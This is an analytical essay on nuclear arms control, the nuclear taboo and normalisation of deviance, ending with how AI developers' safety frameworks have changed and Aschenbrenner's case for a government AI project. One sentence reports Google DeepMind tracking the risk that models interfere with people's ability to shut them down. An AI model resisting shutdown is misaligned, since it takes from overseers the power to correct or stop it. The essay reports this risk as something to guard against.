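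Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of usable nuclear warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year running. New START was in force throughout those nine years, but it limited only the deployed long-range warheads of Russia and the United States. It did not cover China, India, Pakistan or North Korea, all of which have been adding to their stockpiles.

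### Did the NPT stop countries from building the bomb?

Kennedy's forecast is a poor baseline for judging the NPT. The journal article *Is the NPT unraveling?* quotes an even gloomier one he made in 1960, that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Only five had tested a bomb by then. He may have been counting countries that could build one but had not, which would make him less wrong. Even so, by 1964, four years before the NPT existed, the bomb was already spreading more slowly than he had feared.

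A better test would compare countries inside the treaty with similar countries outside it. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reviews 13 statistical studies that attempt this. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

The most careful attempt to measure the NPT's effect is a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They treated each country in each year as a separate case, such as Brazil in 1975, and used what is known about the country to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty. They then paired members with non-members that were very similar on this and other measures, and compared whether they pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated chance that a country did so in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the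 treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it, nearly a sixfold difference.

The treaty's effect is hard to measure because countries choose whether to join. A government that never wanted a bomb loses nothing by signing and gets help with nuclear power. It then appears in the data as a member that stayed non-nuclear, although it would have done so without the treaty. Another government may want a bomb but sign reluctantly because its allies insist, and then have to accept inspectors in its plants. Or a new leader may regret a predecessor's signature but hesitate to expel the inspectors because that would reveal the plan to build a bomb. The treaty restrains both of these governments, but researchers cannot easily identify them, since a government that secretly wants a bomb has every reason to behave like one that doesn't.

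Pairing similar countries reduces this problem only as far as the measured factors capture how much a government wants the bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that an unmeasured factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse their result. This is somewhat reassuring, but a government's private wish for a bomb could easily matter that much. CSIS regards the study as the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can settle the question.

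Another, simpler argument for the treaty is its record. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has left the NPT, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea weakens this record more than that wording suggests, because in 1992, while it was still a member, IAEA inspectors found signs that it had extracted more plutonium than it had declared. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

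Another statistical study, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, separates starting a programme from giving one up. It finds that the non-proliferation regime discourages countries from starting programmes, but that countries which already have them become less likely to give them up. It also finds that countries with the technical means to build a bomb are more likely to pursue one, but also more likely to abandon the effort, because they could easily restart. If that is right, an average effect for the whole treaty hides two effects that partly cancel out.

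### South Korea, Sweden, South Africa and Pakistan

Case histories, unlike the statistics, can sometimes show what a government wanted. The *Foreign Affairs* essay uses several to argue that international institutions often mattered less than pressure or expense.

South Korea began secret work on a bomb in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops. President Park Chung-hee's government arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States offered protection and access to markets, and threatened to end military support if South Korea refused to stop. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

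**Sweden** studied building a bomb for about two decades and had the industry to make one. According to the essay, it stopped because of the cost. Parts of the Swedish armed forces shared that concern, because a bomb would have used up money they wanted for aircraft and other conventional weapons. Sweden had largely given up the idea by the time it signed the NPT in 1968, so its membership is weaker evidence that the treaty itself stopped countries from building bombs.

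**South Africa** went furthest before turning back. It built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them as apartheid was ending. Cuban troops had also begun to leave neighbouring Angola, which removed much of the military case for keeping them. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, after it had taken the weapons apart. It remains the only country to have built its own bombs and given them all up. (Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia in the 1990s, but had not built them.)

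Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It began its nuclear weapons programme after losing a war to India in 1971, and India's nuclear test in 1974 gave it another reason to continue. The United States cut off aid in 1979, but restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, when Washington needed Pakistan's help. It cut the aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998.

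Pakistan's experience fits the argument of *A Subtle Call to Greatness*, a study of how the NPT's members came to extend it indefinitely in 1995. During the Cold War, countries that refused to join could often escape pressure because each superpower needed allies. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States could press them much harder. On this account, the treaty's success in the 1990s owed much to a period of unusual American dominance.

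Still, the essay separates institutions from pressure too sharply. After India's test, the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology from countries that had not ratified the NPT. South Korea ratified it in April 1975, before it gave up the French plant. The treaty gave the United States a specific commitment to demand and inspectors to check that it was kept. Without a treaty, the United States would have had to bargain separately with each country.

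The essay also oversimplifies the role of force when it says Israeli air strikes destroyed the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq built up a large secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered in 1991.

Some countries had little reason to want a bomb. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) quotes Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Fonseca served a military government, before the return to democracy that the essay credits with changing Brazil's nuclear policy. But his own navy was secretly learning to enrich uranium.

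These cases suggest that the NPT probably reduced the number of nuclear states, mostly by influencing countries that were tempted by the bomb but did not consider it essential. The treaty had little effect on countries that badly wanted the bomb and could bear the consequences.

### Why arms control is rare

Governments that already have weapons are harder to restrain, because they would have to give something up. In 2016 the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its economic output on armed forces. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals don't agree to arm less and share the savings.

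Coe and Vaynman argue that rival governments fail to agree on arms control partly because inspectors would learn too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also finds out how the base is laid out, what else is there and perhaps how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because inspectors who could go anywhere would catch any cheating at once, yet governments refuse to give them that access.

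Any deal therefore has to meet what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency and security requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unattractive. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack, or to build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

Their model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. In each period of secret work, the arming state finishes its weapon with probability λ. If it has not finished, its rival detects the work with probability τ. A deal can stop it from cheating if

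δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here *S* is the two states' joint gain from a deal, and so the most the watching state could offer as a reward for keeping it. *G* is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than with neither weapon nor deal. The secret work costs *k*, and δ, which is slightly below 1, discounts future payoffs. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the state forfeits its reward if its rival catches it or if it succeeds and the new weapon becomes known. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus the cost.

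The need for monitoring can grow quickly as secret work becomes more likely to succeed. In an invented example, *S* is 5, *G* is 20, *k* is 0.5 and δ is almost 1. If secret work has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the rival needs about a 22 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, the rival needs about a 62 per cent chance of detection. A country that already understands the technology is harder to hold to a promise because its secret work is more likely to succeed.

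Spies and satellites provide some of this monitoring without permission. If they provide enough, the two states can make a deal with no inspectors. Otherwise they need inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected state, and such a level of inspection may not exist. If inspectors could learn nothing except whether a state was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and however little the two states trusted each other.

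### Four tests of the theory

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count in the dockyards. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, because a factory making civilian aircraft could switch to bombers and only inspectors could have detected this. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed its shortage of military stores, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

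Satellites made it possible to monitor missile numbers, as dockyard spies had done for warships. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972, when each superpower could count the other's missile silos from space. The reliance on satellites also helps to explain why SALT I covered launchers rather than warheads, since satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile.

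The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, needed inspectors because the missiles were small and moved on trucks. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. The final treaty allowed inspections at fewer sites. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

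Iraq is the most disturbing case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as evidence that it was hiding something. But the United States was also trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams, which gave him another reason to obstruct them. The inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived and to the office that both hid the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether a new inspection request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman think that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their claim about the war is a large one, because American leaders had many other reasons for wanting him gone.

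The theory fits the failure of the Baruch Plan well, and Zaidi and Dafoe found the same difficulty there. Whether it explains arms control in general is less certain. Scholars usually judge how dangerous an inspection seemed from what officials said during negotiations, but officials who oppose a treaty for other reasons also have a motive to complain about spies. In the 1987 case, Gorbachev was changing Soviet foreign policy as a whole, so it is hard to tell how much the redesigned inspections contributed.

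Even so, the theory gives a plausible reason why treaties so often limited whatever was easiest to count. The 2015 agreement with Iran followed the same pattern. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but no monitoring of the military bases where explosives tests had reportedly taken place.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

The absence of nuclear war is the most important achievement and the hardest to interpret. If the chance of a nuclear war is the same every year, *p*, and each year is independent, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

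| Annual risk | Chance of no nuclear war in 81 years | Chance of at least one in the next 81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 44% | 56% |
| 3% | 8% | 92% |

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war are decent evidence against an annual risk of 3 per cent, but they barely distinguish a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking those two equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one. The odds would reach twenty to one only after about 330 years without a nuclear war. The difference still matters greatly for planning, because at 1 per cent a year a nuclear war within the next 81 years is more likely than not.

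The risk of nuclear war has not been constant. Only the United States had the bomb until 1949, and October 1962 was far more dangerous than an average month. Close calls can provide some of the evidence about risk that a count of years without nuclear war leaves out.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to an officer on board, the captain had lost contact with Moscow, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, but then changed his mind. Historians disagree about how close he came to firing it.

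On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack at its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to pass the alert up the chain of command, but he decided it was false and reported a malfunction instead. According to the US Defense Department's Irregular Warfare Center, satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for a missile. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors could still have looked for confirmation from radar, so the centre's view that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain seems too strong. But they would have had only minutes, at a time when US-Soviet relations were very bad.

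If each of these two incidents had a one in ten chance of leading to nuclear war, the combined risk was 19 per cent. Spread over 81 years, that comes to about 0.26 per cent a year, which is above the lowest figure in the table even without counting any other crisis. The one in ten figure is a guess. Someone who thinks other officers would have stopped a launch anyway could reasonably put the chance at one in a thousand, and see the same incidents as evidence that the precautions worked.

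Arms control had little to do with how either incident ended. The hotline did not yet exist in 1962, and it could not have helped Petrov in the few minutes he had. Treaties may have prevented other crises by making each superpower less afraid of a surprise attack, but crises that never happened are difficult to count. Deterrence, the taboo on using nuclear weapons, and luck are rival explanations for the long peace. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the *Foreign Affairs* essay, warns in its headline that luck can run out.

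### The treaties in 2026

New START allowed Russia and the United States 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Before it expired in February 2026, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its main limits for another year. Donald Trump did not take up the offer, and promised a "new era of arms control" that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. In September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the administration had since failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

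Both Russia and the United States could add warheads fairly quickly. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that Russia would do so mainly by putting more warheads on each missile as it modernises its forces, while the United States could load more onto its existing missiles or bring empty launchers back into use. China, with 620 warheads, has little incentive to freeze its forces at their current size or to accept the same limits as countries that have more than 5,000 each. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan.

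The size of nuclear arsenals is also becoming harder to determine. Britain stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile in 2021, Russia and the United States stopped exchanging New START data in 2023, and France announced in early 2026 that it would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal, as Kristensen and colleagues report. Analysts can still count silos and submarines in satellite images, but not the warheads in storage.

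The ban on testing is under strain too. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty allowed. It has never formally taken effect because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The Arms Control Association says that American officials accuse China of a secret test in 2020, and that Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". If the United States did resume, Russia and China would have an excuse to do the same.

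Nearly every country is still a member of the NPT. Its review conferences in 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document, and the parties have long argued over how little the nuclear states have done to disarm. *Is the NPT unraveling?* uses a computer analysis of governments' statements at these conferences and finds little sign that nuclear and non-nuclear states are growing further apart. However, this method measures only what diplomats say in public, and a government considering building a bomb would be unlikely to disclose it there.

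If pressure from powerful countries achieved much of what people credit to the treaty, relations between those countries may matter more than how many countries have joined it. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, argues that cooperation between the superpowers underpinned non-proliferation and that their growing rivalry is weakening it. An ally's protection helped persuade South Korea not to build a bomb, and a country that stopped trusting such protection might reconsider.

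Iran shows how the fear of inspection can return. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites, which IAEA inspectors had visited for years. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping prepare the way for the attack, and Iran suspended cooperation with it. By that autumn the IAEA could no longer verify what had become of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to the level weapon designers prefer. Other governments deciding how much to show inspectors now have the bombing to consider, whether or not the inspectors' reports helped the attackers.

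## Did people come to treat nuclear weapons as normal?

In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons "just as soon as people could lay their hands upon them". Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, quotes him among several American leaders who expected the bomb to become just another weapon, as earlier inventions had. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

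Radford was wrong about use, but people can also get used to owning a weapon or planning to use it. Preczewski, in *Normative Factors in U.S. Nuclear Policy*, finds that norms affect American policy on possessing nuclear weapons, though not necessarily in the same way as policy on using them. The claim that the world "got used to the bomb" may therefore be true of owning, planning to use or using nuclear weapons without being true of all three.

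### Owning the weapons and planning to use them

Truman never thought of the bomb as an ordinary weapon. In 1946 he put the stockpile under civilian control, and he later told David Lilienthal that the bomb was for wiping out "women and children and unarmed people". Yet the United States had 720 bombs by his last year in office, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020). The stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in 1967. Owning nuclear weapons became a routine part of defence for the countries that had them.

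In most other countries the opposite happened. Tannenwald (1999) points out in *The Nuclear Taboo* that Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once assumed they would acquire nuclear weapons simply as the latest military technology. Few people in those countries think that way now.

Planning changed fastest under Eisenhower. In October 1953 his National Security Council approved a policy, NSC 162/2, that made nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". The following year NATO adopted plans to answer a conventional Soviet attack in Europe with tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller bombs, shells and missiles meant for the battlefield. These weapons seemed cheaper than a large army. By the early 1960s American soldiers in Germany had a nuclear launcher called the Davy Crockett, which a small crew could fire at targets a few kilometres away.

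On 16 March 1955, during a confrontation with China over islands near Taiwan, a reporter asked President Eisenhower about nuclear weapons. He replied that against strictly military targets he saw no reason not to use them "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Time reported that at another news conference he called the smaller ones "an almost routine part of our equipment". Senator Mike Mansfield warned that trying to fight a limited atomic war might lead to national suicide, according to *Use of Atom Weapons*, an April 1955 newspaper report.

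In a lecture quoted in *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, the economist Thomas Schelling called the bullet remark more an exhortation than a policy decision. That seems right, since people who already regard a weapon as ordinary don't need a president to tell them so. But plans can narrow a government's choices even when nobody has decided to carry them out. A correspondent quoted in The Press' *Atomic War* (1955) observed that Washington was moving away from defending the islands, yet had left itself no effective way to defend them without atomic weapons.

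Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, took planning for nuclear war further in public than almost anyone else. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) includes a table of possible outcomes for the United States, from 2 million dead and an economic recovery taking one year to 160 million dead and a recovery taking a century. Kahn thought these differences mattered a great deal, because if shelters and evacuation could reduce deaths from 80 million to 20 million, a government that refused to make the calculations would be letting people die needlessly. He also wrote that the war "would not preclude normal and happy lives" for most survivors and their descendants.

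Kahn's book appalled many readers. The science writer James Newman called it "a moral tract on mass murder", and Kahn helped inspire the title character of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. Common Dreams presents Kahn as an unusually candid example of how officials thought, and quotes Kahn's former colleague Ellsberg calling the film "basically a documentary". The reaction to the book suggests that planning for nuclear war had become normal for professional planners but much less so for everyone else.

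### How a taboo on use grew

Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. This belief is separate from the fact that nobody has used them since 1945, which could have other causes. The belief did not exist in 1945. About 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings, and the US Air Force saw the bomb as an addition to its existing bombing of cities.

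Poison gas was another precedent, however, since armies had used it in the First World War but not on the battlefields of the Second. After reports of radiation sickness came out of Japan, American officials worried that people would put the bomb in the same category as gas. Groves and the War Department played down the evidence.

Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* describes several forces that led people to treat the bomb as different from other weapons. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, chemical and biological weapons, which gave diplomats a name for the difference. The Soviet Union, which was behind America in nuclear weapons, campaigned against them, and a petition launched by a communist-led peace council in 1950 reportedly collected 500 million signatures. After the Castle Bravo test of 1954, protest movements in North America,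 Western Europe and Japan led people to see the bomb as a kind of poison as well as an explosive. Each crisis that passed without a nuclear attack also made it harder for any leader to break the pattern.

From 1953 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, campaigned against what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. He argued in 1957 that new designs could confine their blast and radiation largely to chosen targets. By the end of the decade the campaign had failed. Eisenhower told Dulles in 1958 that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed their policy. The United States first accepted a legal limit on its right to use nuclear weapons in 1967, when it supported the nuclear-free zone in Latin America.

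### Korea, 1950 to 1953

When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, the United States had hundreds of atomic bombs and China had none. General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander, wanted to use them. State Department officials objected that America would lose its moral standing. One of them, John Emmerson, warned that dropping another atomic bomb on an Asian people would cause revulsion throughout Asia, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015). The air force's chief of staff tested a large conventional bomb on a dam on the Yalu River and reported that only an atomic one would destroy it, but Truman refused to use one.

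There were practical obstacles too. Hardly any American troops had trained for atomic warfare on a battlefield, and practice missions in the autumn of 1951 showed how hard it was to find large groups of enemy soldiers in time to bomb them.

Eisenhower took office in January 1953 wanting to end the Korean War, and the National Security Council discussed using atomic weapons seven times that spring. At one meeting, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Eisenhower admitted that Korea had few good tactical targets, but thought using atomic weapons would be worthwhile if they won a substantial victory. When a civilian adviser urged him to use a couple, he said perhaps they should, but that it would have a very serious effect on America's allies, who expected to be the battleground in any atomic war with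 the Soviet Union. He and Dulles agreed that "somehow or other the tabu" would have to be destroyed, though Dulles conceded that world opinion ruled out using the bomb for the time being.

In May 1953 General Omar Bradley doubted that some proposed targets were suitable for an atomic bomb, according to minutes published by the Office of the Historian. Later that month the US National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the Korean War peace talks collapsed. Under the plan, mustard gas would first drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions. China accepted terms a few weeks later, and the fighting stopped in July.

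The taboo evidently did not prevent Eisenhower's government from planning a nuclear attack. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald claims only that it discouraged a casual decision to use the bomb and so left time for other things to happen. If China had held out another year, the same evidence might now illustrate how weak the taboo was. Dulles (1953) recorded that at a meeting in December 1953, Churchill and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, were still warning the Americans against a quick atomic response that would morally repel most of the world.

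### Was it only prudence?

Sceptics think leaders held back from using nuclear weapons out of self-interest. In Korea, American leaders had few suitable targets, their allies were nervous, and they needed to keep bombs in reserve for a possible war with the Soviet Union. Even the allies' objections were partly practical, because they feared for their own cities.

Tannenwald replies that the practical reasons partly depended on the moral ones. Officers who favoured using the bomb were more likely to find good targets in Korea than those who opposed it. Troops were unready partly because Truman had been reluctant to treat the bomb as a weapon for ordinary battles. This is plausible, but it makes her theory hard to test, since almost any practical objection could rest on a moral one.

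Later wars are better evidence for her argument. The United States lost in Vietnam without using any of its tens of thousands of warheads. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using any. None of those opponents could have retaliated in kind, so simple deterrence does not explain the restraint. Fear of drawing in another nuclear power might explain part of it in Vietnam, but hardly in the Falklands. Prudence may explain the restraint in Korea about as well as the taboo does, but it may explain these later cases less well.

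### How deep does the taboo run?

If using nuclear weapons is taboo, people should reject it even when it would work better than the alternative. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) argues that, under a taboo, changing the costs and benefits should not easily change beliefs about what is wrong.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran such a test for *Atomic Aversion* (2013). The polling firm YouGov recruited a representative sample of Americans, who read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles. Either option would kill about 1,000 civilians, but the researchers varied the odds of success between groups. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino described a war with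 Iran to another YouGov sample. Respondents could choose an invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers or a nuclear attack on an Iranian city, meant to force Iran to surrender.

| Survey | What the respondents read | Preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| Syria | Each kind of strike has a 90 per cent chance of success | About 19% |
| Syria | Nuclear strike 90 per cent, conventional strike 45 per cent | About 51% |
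| Iran | The bomb kills 100,000 civilians | About 56% |
| Iran | The bomb kills 2 million civilians | About 48% |

Only 19 per cent of Americans preferred the nuclear strike when the conventional one worked equally well, so most do have some aversion to nuclear weapons. But for many of them, a military advantage outweighed that aversion. In another version of the Iran survey, conventional bombing would kill the 100,000 civilians, and about 67 per cent preferred that to the invasion. So making the attack nuclear put off only about 11 per cent of respondents. Most of the others seem to have had little objection to killing civilians on that scale by either means.

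Later studies give a more mixed picture but do not show a strong taboo. Schwartz (2024) notes that an influential American policy paper of 1950 predicted that foreigners would condemn a nuclear attack more than Americans would. But in experiments in the United States and India, between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear strikes even when a foreign country carried them out, according to Lawfare. Respondents were no less supportive when a partner country attacked than when their own did. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated the Iran survey and found that support fell when they prompted people to consider the law or ethics of bombing civilians.

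Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the surveys' invented scenarios leave out real political stakes. Respondents also don't face the advisers, allies and lawyers who would argue with a president. The taboo may therefore be stronger in governments than among the public. Yet in Tannenwald's account, public opinion did much to restrain Eisenhower. If the surveys are right, a president who wanted to use the bomb today in a war with heavy losses could probably count on considerable public support. The taboo looks more like a habit of governments, backed by a public that mildly prefers other weapons, than a deep moral prohibition.

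### Numbing and the normalisation of deviance

The Iran survey also illustrates what the psychologist Paul Slovic calls psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. Raising the death toll from 100,000 to 2 million cut the share who preferred the strike by about 8 percentage points. The share who said they would approve if the president ordered the strike stayed just under 60 per cent.

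Slovic and his colleagues found the same pattern in a peaceful setting in the 1990s. They asked people to judge an aid programme that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People valued it more when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs describes numbing as a way the mind protects itself from unbearable losses, and raises concerns about its effect on American presidents, who have sole authority to order a nuclear launch.

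*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which numbing and strong emotions raised support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with punitive attitudes. Even opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting as the expected number of American military deaths rose. Slovic and Lin (2020) see little evidence that people have changed how they think about nuclear weapons since Einstein called for new thinking after the Second World War.

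Numbing helps explain how Kahn could compare 20 million deaths with 80 million so calmly. It doesn't explain normalisation very well, because normalisation is a change over time and numbing seems to be a fairly constant limit on human feeling. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a gradual process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986, killing seven astronauts.

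Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found some damage. They studied it, decided there was still a margin of safety and allowed the next flight. When damage appeared again, they had a precedent for accepting it, and when it was worse, they widened what they would accept. On an unusually cold morning, a seal failed. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Each departure from the standard that does no harm becomes part of a new standard. She found that the engineers had mostly followed their own procedures, so nobody had to be reckless for it to happen.

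A run of successful shuttle launches is only weak evidence of safety, as are the years without nuclear war. The shuttle flew 24 successful missions before *Challenger* was lost on the 25th. If every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still be about a 38 per cent chance of 24 successes in a row. People who take the nuclear near-misses as proof that the safeguards work have even less data.

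### Are AI developers getting used to the risk?

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, which state which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do before building or releasing such a model. If the normalisation claim is true of AI, these promises should weaken as models become more capable and no catastrophe follows.

A company may weaken a promise because it has learned more about the danger, so a weaker promise alone doesn't prove normalisation. Relaxing a rule would count as learning if the company did so after testing for the particular danger the rule addressed, especially if it had said beforehand what results would justify the change and let outsiders check them. A company that was learning would probably also tighten some rules. Relaxing a rule because nothing had gone wrong so far, or because a new model was about to break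 it, would count as normalisation.

Anthropic made the boldest promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not meet the safety standards it had set for them. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a promise to publish regular reports on risk, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead.

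This was a serious retreat, but it is poor evidence of normalisation. Anthropic's reason was rivalry, the same force that is supposed to make dangerous technologies inevitable, and it did not argue that the danger had turned out to be small. Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of things going very badly suggests that he is still worried. The retreat may still affect everyone else in much the same way as normalisation would.

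An episode in May 2025 looks more like Vaughan's account. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied its next level of security. About a week before releasing the model, Anthropic narrowed that level so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. But Anthropic also applied the stricter safeguards before it was certain that the model needed them, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

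OpenAI's framework of December 2023 listed persuasion among the dangers it would track. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list, saying its usage rules would deal with the problem. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, along with the risk that models might interfere with people's ability to shut them down. The two companies had similar technology but reached opposite conclusions about a similar danger, so it is doubtful that new evidence alone drove either decision.

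Some developers may never have thought the danger intolerable. Common Dreams compares today's AI leaders to Herman Kahn. It quotes Altman saying in 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was already joking about the risk then, so normalisation isn't needed to explain why he tolerates it.

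The public has not relaxed much about AI either. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was still 50 per cent in 2025. The share who had used ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, from 18 to 34 per cent, but this familiarity did not, on the whole, reassure people. However, Pew's question covers everyday worries as well as catastrophe, and the nuclear surveys suggest caution about polls that ask people how they feel without giving them a choice to make. Many Americans who preferred to avoid nuclear weapons changed their minds when avoiding them had a serious drawback. An equivalent test for AI would ask whether people would still want a dangerous model held back if they believed China was about to release one.

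## Does the Manhattan Project show that states should race to build advanced AI?

The Manhattan Project shows that a government can turn new physics into a weapon within a few years, but not that states should race to build advanced AI. Whether racing is wise also depends on what the winner would gain and what its rivals would do in the meantime. Some people in Washington and Silicon Valley think the United States has to build advanced AI first if China might otherwise do so, and they cite the project as proof that a democracy can win such a race.

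### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest case in *The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He presents it mainly as a forecast. He expects the US government to have taken charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, because officials would not leave it to a start-up, just as they would not have let one build the atomic bomb. He thinks a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government is more likely than outright nationalisation, with a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

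Aschenbrenner also thinks the government ought to take over AI development, although he would almost never recommend this for other industries. He argues that a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that China could erase that lead by stealing a finished model from a company with poor security. He doesn't want a chief executive to command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also expects competing companies to neglect safety, and thinks a country can take precautions only if it is well ahead of its rivals. With such a lead, it could delay the next training run by three months if tests of a new system gave unclear results.

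His diplomatic plan also draws on nuclear history. Democracies would pool their efforts, as Britain and the United States did for the bomb in the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Other countries, including some that are not democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not attack them with superintelligence. In return, they would not build their own, much as most countries agreed not to build nuclear weapons under the NPT.

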